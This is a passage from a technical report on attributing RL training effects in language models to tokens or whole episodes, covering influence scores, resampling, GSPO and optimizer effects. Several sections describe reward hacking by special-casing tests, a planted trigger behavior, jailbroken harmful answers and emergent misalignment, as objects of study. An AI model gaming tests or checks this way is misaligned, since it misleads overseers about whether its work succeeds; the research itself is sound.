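*Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later extended the score to tokens in correct rollouts. A token's score is positive if its update makes the group's correct answers more likely. In a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model, most tokens scored near zero and a few had large scores. Correct and wrong rollouts both contained tokens with positive scores and tokens with negative scores, so the cancellation in the worked example also occurs in practice.

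They then trained models only on tokens whose absolute score exceeded a threshold. In two more versions, they also multiplied each advantage by a factor slightly above or below 1, depending on the sign of the score. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests, with the model always outputting its most probable next token.

| Model | GRPO, all tokens | Large scores only | Positive scores weighted up | Negative scores weighted up |
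|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 10.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.8 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.7 | 43.3 | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 | 23.3 | 24.4 | 21.0 |

On the Qwen models, training only on the tokens with large scores matched training on all tokens. On Llama it did about two points worse, although the model solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts (54.4 percent, against 47.2 percent for GRPO). The runs on Llama and the smallest Qwen model also kept some high-entropy tokens without large scores, about 4 percent of all tokens, so their results don't reflect the score alone.

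When Deng and colleagues used entropy instead of the score to choose the same number of tokens in each text, the two sets often overlapped by around 90 percent. This follows from the formula, because a confident, low-entropy prediction has a small error and therefore a small coupling to anything. Unlike entropy, the score also has a sign, which shows whether an update helps or hurts.

The evidence for the sign is weaker. Favoring positive tokens and favoring negative tokens both beat GRPO on all three Qwen models, just as opposite divergence weights both helped in *Sparse but Critical*. The largest gain, 4.1 points on the 7B model, comes from nine more correct answers on the three smallest tests. The researchers expect that strengthening positive tokens makes the model more confident in correct answers, while strengthening negative ones preserves alternatives. Given 256 attempts, the version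 that favors negative tokens solved more problems than GRPO, 76.7 percent against 72.5 on the 1.5B model. But if favoring positive tokens made correct answers more likely, a single sampled answer should also be right more often. On the two AIME tests and AMC, single-answer accuracy instead fell from 21.3 to 18.1 percent on the 1.5B model and from 28.6 to 26.6 percent on the 7B model. A score that predicts the effect of one update on training texts may therefore be a poor predictor of a whole run's result.

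Its main practical advantage is that it takes little extra compute. The training program already runs the model over every rollout, so it can save the last hidden vectors and compute the scores from them. It first adds up the gradients of all the tokens in correct answers in one matrix $B$. Each token's score is then $A\,(e_y - p)^\top B\, h$, up to scaling, with no separate backward pass. On the 1.5B model this took 37 of the 834 seconds in a training step. Building $B$ from refusals, flattery or special-cased tests instead of correct answers could give a token score for a disposition that also takes little compute, although the score would still cover only the output layer.

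### Looking for a planted behavior

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, compared token and rollout gradients on a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer a nonsense word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT". Training began with a short round of imitation on ten examples, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO. Some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT" received a large bonus, but only during the first 200 GRPO steps. Each gradient covered all the model's weights and was compressed to 65,536 numbers.

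Whole-rollout gradients gave unstable results across three training runs. After a correction for each text's fluency, they ranked a rollout with the behavior above one without it for the same prompt 49, 62 and 63 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The gradient of the trigger token pointed partly toward the behavior's gradient in all three runs, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. Nautiyal concludes that the few relevant tokens are hard to detect in the gradient of a long response and that token-level attribution is more promising.

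This result is weaker evidence for token scores than it first appears. The behavior's gradient came from the same trigger token in the model's own responses, so a positive similarity mainly shows that the token's gradient is consistent across responses. A stronger test would score every token in a rollout and check whether the tokens from which the model learned the behavior rank highest, including any before the trigger.

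The experiment shows how much the context of the target matters. When "QZXBT" instead appeared at the start of a reply in the target, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The overlap of prediction errors can't be negative for two positions with the same token, so under the output-layer formula, a negative similarity would have to come from the hidden states. A behavior's gradient should therefore come from texts in which the behavior occurs naturally.

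### Resampling from a position

Gradients predict what an update will do. Resampling, the earlier method of finishing a rollout many times from one position, measures credit for reward instead. Let $V_t$ be the expected reward when the model continues from the text before token $t$. As *OPPO* (2026) sets out, the ideal credit for a token is the change in expected reward that it causes, and the credits add up to the final reward minus the starting value:

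$$c_t = V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \sum_t c_t = R - V_1.$$

In the coding example, the model starts with a 25 percent chance of passing the test. The chance is 30 percent just before "return", 95 percent just after it and 100 percent at the end. Scoring tokens by how much they change this chance gives the opening a total of 0.05, "return" 0.65 and the rest a total of 0.05, which adds up to 0.75. GRPO instead gives every token the full 0.75, before dividing by the standard deviation.

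*VinePPO* (2024) brought this method into language-model training. It holds that PPO's second network estimates the value of unfinished texts poorly, so it replaces the network with the average reward of several continuations. This estimate is unbiased, and *VinePPO* consistently outperformed PPO on mathematics. The method works because giving the model the partial text again restores the intermediate state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that rounding makes the restored state slightly different from the original, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends measuring the noise this adds.

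The main obstacle is the number of continuations. Sampling eight at every position of a 4,000-token rollout would mean generating 32,000 continuations to score one text. Eight per position is also too few, because near a 50 percent success rate, the difference between two estimates from eight continuations each has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point change at two standard errors would take about 800 continuations on each side of the token.

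Newer methods therefore choose where to resample. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, compares two ways of doing this. One returns to a random reasoning step. The other asks the model to find the faulty step in its own wrong answer, samples several new endings from there and learns from their rewards. The second method consistently beat both GRPO and random resets across models and reasoning tests, without outside supervision. Its advantage over random resets suggests that the position matters, not just the extra sampling.

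*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) scores tokens without resampling, by comparing each token's probability in a finished text with its probability after a prompt that adds counterfactual information about the outcome. Across 400 rollouts, words such as "But", "So", "Let" and "Wait" were among the tokens that most often had large shifts, while digits and operators dominated the near-zero shifts. As with entropy and divergence, the same word can have both high and low values. "The" had a large upward shift 6,787 times under one type of prompt and a near-zero shift 71,076 times. This method takes much less compute than resampling, but it measures how the model's predictions respond to a hint about the outcome, which may differ from the token's effect on the chance of success.

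### Resampling for a behavior

A resampling experiment can measure outcomes other than reward, such as whether the finished code special-cases the test. Suppose that on another task a general parser and a special case would each pass the tests 90 percent of the time. Writing "return" then doesn't change the expected reward, but it might raise the chance of special-casing from 20 to 100 percent. Only a score based on the behavior would identify this token.

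*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies resampling to the sentences in a model's reasoning and compares the distributions of final answers. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, sentences that make plans or deal with uncertainty mattered more than sentences that compute or recall facts. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives the measure as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\, p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}) \,\big\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ kept}) \,\big],$$

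counting only replacements that differ clearly in meaning from the original sentence. If the model special-cases the test 90 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent of the time without it, the importance is 0.51. The measure has no sign, so one has to look at the two percentages to see the direction.

A low value can be misleading because the model may write the same idea again later. If we remove "The test only checks 1h30m", the model might write the same observation two sentences later and special-case the test anyway. *Thought Branches* calls this resilience and proposes a stricter measure that compares only texts where the idea never returns. Such repetition may be common for dispositions, since a model with a strong tendency has many opportunities to express it. Scores for single positions would then underestimate their combined contribution.

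### Which question each method answers

The methods in the table can disagree about a token without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things.

| Method | What it compares | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | An episode's gradient with a reference gradient | Training cause, by episode |
| Deng and colleagues | A token's output-layer gradient with those of correct answers | Training cause, by token |
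| Nautiyal | Rollout and token gradients with a planted behavior's gradient | Training cause, by both units |
| *VinePPO* and *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* | Rewards of different continuations | Credit for reward |
| *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* | A token's probability with and without outcome information | Credit for reward, indirectly |
| *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* | Final answers with and without a sentence | Effect on the answer, which is credit for reward only if the reward depends on that answer |
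| *Sparse but Critical* | The base and trained models' predictions | Place of change |

The opening "Let's see" contributes nothing to the reward, but GRPO still reinforces it. If $f$ measures how often the model opens with those words, they could have the highest token score in the rollout. The token "return" contributes most to the reward, but reinforcing it may barely affect special-casing in another programming language if the model represents the two contexts differently.

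The gradient and resampling methods can also work together. Resampling all 4,000 positions with 800 continuations each would take 3.2 million continuations. If token gradients narrowed the list to 20 tokens, resampling before and after each one with the same precision would take 32,000. A token that scores high on both methods leads to the behavior within its own rollout, and training on it should make the behavior more likely elsewhere. One could test that prediction by repeating the update with those tokens masked, repeating it again with the same number of random tokens masked, and measuring the behavior on new prompts after each update.

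## The case for keeping the episode as the unit

Methods that score tokens all start from a training signal that covers the whole rollout. Those who favor keeping the episode as the unit argue that splitting this signal produces token scores more precise than the evidence supports. They also point out that a developer can drop a rollout from training, but it is much less clear what dropping a single token would mean.

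### What one reward can identify

In the coding example, the rollout that special-cased the test received a reward of 1. The table shows two ways to divide that reward among the rollout's tokens. Tokens not listed receive zero.

| Token | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|
| "test" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "return" | 1 | 0.3 |
| "90" | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The checker returns only the total reward, so a single rollout can't show how to divide it correctly among the tokens. GRPO treats every division the same because its advantage depends only on the total. In a rollout of 4,000 tokens, the reward fixes the sum of the tokens' credits but leaves 3,999 of them free. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this difficulty as one reason credit assignment remains an active research problem.

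*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how little information a reward carries. The information per episode grows with the number of tokens in supervised learning, where each token is a target, but stays roughly constant in policy-gradient training. The article assumes one bit per rollout, so a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 rollouts for each provides at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable numbers, nearly ten times as many, and training it worked as well as full fine-tuning in the experiments. At one bit per rollout, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied 5.3 million bits.

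A binary reward carries at most one bit per rollout. It carries 0.81 bits if the model earns it a quarter of the time, and none if the model always or never earns it. Identifying one decisive token among 4,000 takes about 12 bits, so a single reward doesn't carry enough information to identify it.

Defenders of the token-level view can reply that this argument concerns which tokens earned the reward rather than which tokens caused the change in the weights. The influence formula needs the advantage, which is available to the training program, and the gradients, which follow from the text and the weights. Both divisions in the table lead to the same update, so they give each token the same influence score. The reward sets the sign and overall size of the update, but the sampled text determines which weights move and by how much. Resampling from inside the rollout also collects more rewards,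 so the one-bit limit on assigning credit for reward applies only if there is no further sampling.

### The noise in a single token's score

Suppose we want to know how updates at one position affect a behavior $f$. Write $u(v)$ for the inner product of $\nabla f$ with the gradient of the log-probability of token $v$ at that position. The score of the sampled token is its advantage times $u$. Averaged over the tokens that the model might have sampled there, $u$ is zero, by the same argument that makes a baseline harmless. If the advantage has no link to the token chosen at that position, the expected score is therefore zero, however strongly the token is related to the behavior. With a link, it is

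$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(Q(v),\ u(v)\big),$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average advantage of rollouts that continue with $v$.

A real link between a token and the test result can be hard to see in one sample. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "return" or "parse", with $u$ equal to +0.4 for "return" and −0.4 for "parse". The test then passes 30 percent of the time after "return" and 20 percent after "parse". With advantages of +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure, the expected score is about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.40. A single score has the right sign only 55 percent of the time. The average would reach twice its standard error only after about 300 rollouts through this position.

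Averaging works well where situations repeat. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a 16-square grid using four possible moves. Each training round had 2,048 recorded steps, so most combinations of square and move came up many times. The researchers estimated each move's true advantage by averaging over the repeats, then dropped steps whose training advantage had the wrong sign. This improved learning about as much as filtering by influence scores. In MiniGrid, which has many more possible situations, the same rule did worse than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that too few repeats made the averages noisy.

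For a language model, the situation is the entire preceding text, which rarely repeats after the first few tokens. An investigator would therefore have to pool similar positions, such as every place where the model has just written that a test checks only one input. The average describes a kind of position instead of a particular token in a particular rollout. It also depends on how the positions are grouped, and effects in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

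Switching to episodes does not remove this noise. If an episode's reward has no link to what the model wrote, the episode's score also has an expected value of zero, and adding up its tokens can't average out a lucky reward that they all share. When a lucky reward reinforces a pleasantry, the update still changes the model, and the token score measures that change correctly to first order, but it doesn't predict what another run would do. Over thousands of steps, though, many of the highest-scoring tokens could be lucky ones whose effects later updates cancel, so a ranking from one run needs an independent check.

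### Should the ratio cover the whole response?

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that training should correct for changes in the model at the level of the response, because that is where the reward applies. Importance ratios correct for such changes only on average over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token from each next-token distribution, so they consider its token-level ratios mostly noise, which builds up over long responses. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses one ratio for all the tokens in a response:

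$$s(y) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y|}.$$

GSPO uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios and clips whole responses, with an upper limit of 1.0004 in the GSPO paper's experiments. For a 4,000-token response, this limit lets the probability of the full response rise about fivefold, since $1.0004^{4000} \approx 5$. If one token's probability in a rewarded response rose from 0.01 to 0.06 and the others stayed the same, clipping would remove the updates for all 4,000 tokens. Whether a token contributes to the gradient can therefore depend on every other token in the response.

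"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" compares GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with each batch of rollouts split into four gradient steps. With the same compute, GSPO reached better training accuracy and benchmark scores, although it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After one update, about 10 percent of the subnetworks chosen for the same rollout had changed, which made the ratios of new to old token probabilities fluctuate. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed an extra procedure that reuses the old choices.

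The same Qwen team later provided a defense of token-level objectives. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and approximate the ratio for the whole response by

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

If every token in a 4,000-token text became 0.01 percent likelier, the product would be 1.49 and the approximation 1.40. At 0.1 percent, the product would be about 55 and the approximation 5, so the approximation holds only while the model stays close to the one that wrote the text. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the token-level gradient equals the true gradient when the two models are identical. In the Qwen team's experiments, the plain policy gradient with token-level corrections was the most stable method when each batch was used for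 one update. With several updates per batch, training also needed clipping and the fixed choice of subnetworks.

It is also unclear how much GSPO's ratio contributes to its results. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO-style training with and without the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that most of GSPO's effect comes from clipping whole responses. *VESPO* (2026) points out that normalizing by length biases the correction. In the example above, the text has become five times as likely, but GSPO weights it by only 1.0004.

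For attribution, it matters more that GSPO's gradient is still a sum over tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues also include a variant that allows a different advantage for each token. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a unit between the token and the full response, dividing the response into segments according to token entropy. Using the same unit for the importance ratio and the reward can make training more stable, but it doesn't show that all parts of a response contribute equally to a behavior.

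### Adam, clipping and later rollouts

The exact sum in the influence formula assumes a plain gradient step, but most training uses AdamW or the closely related Adam. These optimizers divide out the size of the gradient, so their first step moves a weight by about one unit, the learning rate. Suppose one token pushes a weight by +3 and another by −1. The sum is +2, and the weight moves up by one unit. Removing the second token changes the sum to +3 but leaves the step the same. Removing the first makes the weight move down by one unit instead, a difference of two. The separate effects of removing each token, zero and two units, don't add up to the actual step of one. Later steps are less extreme because the running average already includes many earlier gradients.

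Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters in supervised training. They removed single examples from single steps, retrained, and compared the results with predictions from two influence formulas. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient steps | Formula for AdamW |
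|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modeling the right optimizer roughly doubled the correlations, but the ranking was still poor for Llama at the higher learning rate. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, where the predictions could be better or worse.

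Clipping makes a token's gradient change abruptly. With an upper limit of 1.2, a rewarded token whose ratio is 1.199 keeps its full gradient, while one at 1.201 has none. When training takes several steps on the same rollouts, masking a token in the first step slightly changes the other tokens' ratios, and some of them may cross the limit in the second step. An influence score based on slopes doesn't capture these jumps.

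An update also changes the rollouts the model generates later. If one update raises the share of special-cased solutions from 5 to 6 percent, the next thousand rollouts contain about ten more of them, and each can be rewarded. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend influence scores to include these later effects. They define the effect of a training sample as the change in $f$ at the end of training if they remove the sample from one update and continue training, generating new rollouts as needed. They estimate this effect by propagating the small change in weights through each later update. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some samples that looked harmful within their own round were beneficial several rounds later.

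To test the estimate, Liu and colleagues removed subsets of the data from two rounds of training on two simulated robots and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a score that ignores how later updates carry the change forward. Leaving the effect on later rollouts out of the estimate made almost no difference (0.191 against 0.192 on one robot, 0.218 both ways on the other). But two rounds leave little time for a behavior to reinforce itself, and Liu and colleagues say this effect could be larger elsewhere. They also replaced clipping with a penalty on changes in the model, because their method needs a smooth objective.

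These problems weaken predictions about retraining, but they apply to whole episodes as well as to tokens. Liu and colleagues' estimate is the inner product of a sample's gradient with a vector that doesn't depend on the sample. Using a single token's gradient instead gives an estimate for that token, and the token estimates add up to the episode's. With Adam, each token also has an exact share of the weight change if the scaling factors are fixed at their values from the actual run, but that share no longer equals the effect of training without the token.

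### Removing a rollout and masking a token

Removing a rollout takes away both its text and its gradients, but "training without this token" can mean two different experiments. The first masks the gradient at "return" and leaves the word in the context of everything after it. The code that special-cases the test still receives an advantage of +1.73, so the model still learns to write such code after such a sentence. The hidden states behind those later gradients also depend on the word. The second experiment deletes "return" and lets the model continue, which produces a different rollout that may earn a different reward.

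However, removing a rollout is also ambiguous under GRPO. If the program drops the successful rollout before computing advantages, only failures remain and the prompt contributes nothing. If it drops the rollout afterwards, the three failed attempts at a parser keep their advantages of −0.58, and the update makes parsers less likely, with no positive advantage to offset this. If the program instead removes one failed rollout and recomputes the advantages, the other rollouts' advantages change too, and the successful one's falls from +1.73 to +1.41.

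Masking a token is useful because it leaves the text, the reward and the advantages of all other tokens unchanged in that update. It tests only whether the gradient at that token contributed to the behavior, which is also how "training cause" is defined. The broader question of what would have happened if the model had never written the word requires resampling.

### When two tokens only work together

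Some behaviors need several steps. Suppose that to special-case a test, the model must first write "only" when noting that the test covers one input, and later write "return" instead of continuing with the parser. Each choice starts at a probability of 1 percent, and repeating one rollout's updates over training could raise each to 50 percent.

| Which probability training raises | Chance of special-casing |
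|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01% |
| "only" | 0.5% |
| "return" | 0.5% |
| Both | 25% |

Raising either probability alone has almost no effect. A prediction from the slopes at the start gives each token 0.49 percentage points, or 0.98 in total, while the actual gain is 24.99. Undoing one change at a time in the finished model errs in the other direction, attributing 24.5 points to each token and almost twice the actual gain to the two together. Resampling the original model's text attributes nearly all of the gain to the later word, because the chance of special-casing rises from 0.01 to 1 percent after "only" and to 100 percent after "return". The smooth cross-sampling curves don't rule out such combinations, because they average over many responses.

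Treating the rollout as one unit avoids dividing the 24.99 points. But this is a reason to retrain without the rollout rather than score it by its gradient, since its first-order score would also be only 0.98. Two rollouts can interact in the same way if one teaches the first step and the other teaches the second.

Token-level methods can test combinations directly. There are about 8 million pairs among 4,000 tokens, but only 190 among 20 candidates from a first screening. A Shapley value, which averages a token's effect over every order in which training could add the tokens, would give "only" and "return" 12.5 points each. This is a reasonable way to divide the total, but it doesn't show that neither token works alone, so one should also report the four percentages.

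### Whole responses in practice

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu and colleagues used episodes as the unit for language models but single steps for games and simulated robots. They used the same kind of gradient score as Shu and colleagues, with a target such as expected reward, and computed it within one round of PPO. In each round, they dropped some of the samples with negative scores and trained on the rest. On six control and navigation tasks, this reduced the number of rounds needed to match ordinary training by 20 to 67 percent. Dropping random samples instead made learning worse.

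For the language-model test, the researchers trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-weight model, to write less toxic text. The model continued short prompts with 30 tokens, and a classifier scored each continuation. Each prompt and its continuation received one influence score, with a target that emphasized the classifier's score at the end. Filtering removed about half of the data in each round, and the model surpassed ordinary training in less than half as many rounds and about a quarter of the total running time. The researchers measured toxicity with different prompts and a different classifier from those used in training, so the model had not just learned to satisfy one classifier.

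Liu and colleagues later applied their longer-range scores to a similar task. Training with their filter reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as Hu and colleagues' method. Episode scores can therefore help change a model's disposition, even when they only approximate the effect of retraining.

Neither experiment compared episode scores with token scores on the language model. A decisive token's effect is also easier to detect in a 30-token continuation than in a 4,000-token solution. If the scores of unrelated tokens vary independently, the noise in the total score is about 12 times as large for the longer text.

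Experiments on single steps favor units finer than the episode. Hu and colleagues found that many of the most harmful steps in FrozenLake had advantages with the wrong sign, such as a good move that training penalized. This can happen in PPO when the value network estimates a step badly, and it happens in GRPO whenever a failed rollout contains a sound step. Dropping the whole rollout would remove the misleading penalty on that step, but also the useful penalty on the error that caused the failure.

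## Whether findings on mathematics carry over to dispositions

Most of the experiments so far measured correct answers, which the checker also rewards. In studies of dispositions, the behavior being studied can differ from the behavior being rewarded. A coding run, for example, rewards passing tests, while researchers may want to know whether the model later cheats, flatters or refuses on prompts unrelated to code. A token that accounts for much of a gain in accuracy might therefore contribute nothing to a disposition learned in the same run. The toxicity experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues applied policy gradients to a disposition, but they scored whole continuations.

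### Where chat and refusal training change a model

Researchers used token-by-token comparison to study assistant behavior before they used it to study RLVR. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) applied the rank comparison described earlier to answers that assistant models wrote by always choosing the most probable token. Over 1,000 examples, 77.7 percent of the tokens were also the base model's most probable token, and 92.2 percent were in its top three. They call positions where the token fell outside the top three shifted. Many of the tokens at these positions set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and others belong to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carry knowledge were mostly at positions where the two models agreed.

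These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and a small number of shifted tokens doesn't show that a policy gradient produced the change. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2-Chat had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that people are predicted to prefer. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, but the share of shifted positions was between 5 and 7 percent in all three pairs. In mathematics, Huan and colleagues found an average rank shift about ten times as large after imitation as after GRPO. The two studies may differ because of their data, since learning to sound like an assistant probably changes fewer words than learning another model's way of reasoning.

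The shifts also fade as a response goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five, and near the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1. Once the opening has set the style, the base model mostly continues in it. Lin and colleagues could also replace much of the training with a prompt. Base models given three example answers and a set of instructions matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat in their evaluation. This resembles the AIME experiment in which the word "Alright" recovered a third of the gain from GRPO.

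The link between uncertainty and change also appears in both mathematics and assistant training, although the evidence is more precise in mathematics. *What Broke & Why* reports a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much reinforcement learning changed its log-probability. The most uncertain 5 percent of tokens accounted for half of the total change. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a token with a probability of 0.999 has almost no room to rise. The measurement used mathematical text, and the paper warns against assuming the same for agents that use tools. For assistant training, *Nudging* (2024) found that base and trained models disagree more often where the base model is less certain. The probability of the base model's first choice predicted well which positions training had changed.

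For refusal, the changes from training are concentrated at even fewer positions. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then ran base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B over these answers and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two versions of each model at each token. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they used text that the trained model would hardly ever write. The low divergence at later tokens therefore means that safety training has done little to change how the model continues a harmful answer once it has begun.

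Qi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that RLHF rewards the model only for its own responses. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it gets little training on how to recover from one. If the chance of a harmful opening has fallen to 1 in 1,000 and GRPO samples eight rollouts per prompt, only about 0.8 percent of groups would contain one. In the other groups, all eight rollouts refuse, so the rewards are probably equal, which would make the advantages zero. In mathematics, a wrong start still leads to thousands of tokens of reasoning that training can reward or penalize, which may be one reason the changes are spread more widely through the response.

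Later work shows that where training changes a response depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order in which DPO presents its preference data and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard DPO, and the total over the response was about three times as large in all three models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its reply, and finds that the change moves from the refusal's opening words to those tokens. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, which is good evidence that the decision tokens control the reply. Token swaps gave similar evidence for mathematics.

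All of these measurements show where the change occurs. They don't identify the training tokens whose gradients taught the model to refuse, and most of them compare models that went through more than one kind of training.

### Honest solutions that taught hacking

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tests whether removing every episode that shows a bad behavior keeps a model from learning it. The behavior is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The tasks resemble the coding example used throughout this report. Each prompt contains a programming problem and some test cases, one of which is wrong, so a program can pass all of them only by treating the wrong one as a special case.

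The experiment had four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the task) telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It hacked 28 percent of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining hacks. They also checked the data by hand, and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
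3. They deleted the instruction to hack from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions, including the reasoning that came before the code.
4. They measured how often the model hacked on new problems of the same kind.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often, although every training example ended in an honest solution. When the researchers left the original system prompt in the training data, hacking went down. The rest of the text was the same in both cases, so the increase depends on pairing that text with a prompt that doesn't ask for hacks.

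The reasoning is the likely cause of the increased hacking, because the final code in the training examples is honest. The model mentions the test cases in 50 percent of the reasoning traces, states an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and notes that a test is wrong in 20 percent. In one trace, it considers working around the incorrect expectations, then decides to write the correct logic first. Fine-tuning raises the probability of all these words, just as GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of a successful rollout. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training on hack-related reasoning increases hacking even when the outcome is honest.

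One control tests whether the effect depends on the model that wrote the data. GPT-4o became more likely to hack after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, became less likely to hack but still did so more than versions trained with the original system prompt. Something in the text therefore carries over between models. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, where no judge has to decide what counts as a hack.

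However, no control separates the effect of the reasoning tokens from that of the code. Readers of the post proposed training on the code alone, rewriting the reasoning, or masking the loss at the reasoning tokens. Azarbal agreed that the first two would be valuable. Half of the traces never mention a test, and seven of the ten that Azarbal sampled looked innocent, so some of the effect could come from less visible features of the text.

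Honest examples could increase hacking in one model and reduce it in another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model hacks in 50 percent of the responses that mention the tests and in 5 percent of the others. Training on honest examples, half of which mention the tests, teaches it to mention them half the time, and the honest endings lower both hacking rates by 40 percent, to 30 and 3 percent. The overall hacking rate is then 16.5 percent, which is higher than before if the model rarely mentioned the tests and lower if it usually did.

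| How often the model mentions tests before training | Hacking before | Hacking after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 16.5% |

The first model hacks more after training because it now reasons about the tests five times as often. The second model already reasoned about the tests more often than the training examples do, so it hacks less after training. This matches the pattern in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although those results don't establish the mechanism.

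The training was supervised fine-tuning, and a policy gradient could change the result. Suppose we trained the first model in the table with GRPO on its own rollouts, giving 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a hack. Rollouts that mention the tests would average a reward of 0.5, and the others 0.95. On average, the updates would make mentions of the tests *less* likely, because the penalty for a hack also applies to the reasoning that leads to it. Azarbal and colleagues removed hacks from the data instead of penalizing them. Their result would apply to reinforcement learning if thinking about the tests also helped the model solve problems honestly, or if a developer sampled rollouts with one prompt and trained with another. They say their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

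The experiment is strong evidence against judging an episode by its outcome, but weaker evidence against using whole episodes as the unit of attribution. An influence score for a whole episode could still flag an honest solution with suspicious reasoning, although the honest code might offset part of the reasoning's contribution to the score.

Filtering by outcome sometimes works. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied a Qwen2.5-7B model that learned to hack during supervised fine-tuning and then hacked more during reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed all hacking examples from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the run, and the model still solved the real task about 78 percent of the time. If the fine-tuning examples came from an ordinary prompt, those without hacking would contain little reasoning about hacks, which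 would fit Azarbal and colleagues' explanation. The experiment tests which training episodes cause the hacking, and its second stage is a real policy-gradient run.

### When hacking spreads to other behavior

A disposition is hardest to trace when it appears far from the training task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with public models. They trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models with DAPO on programming problems whose scoring program had three known weaknesses. Passing the tests earned 4 points and using the right format for reasoning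 earned 1.

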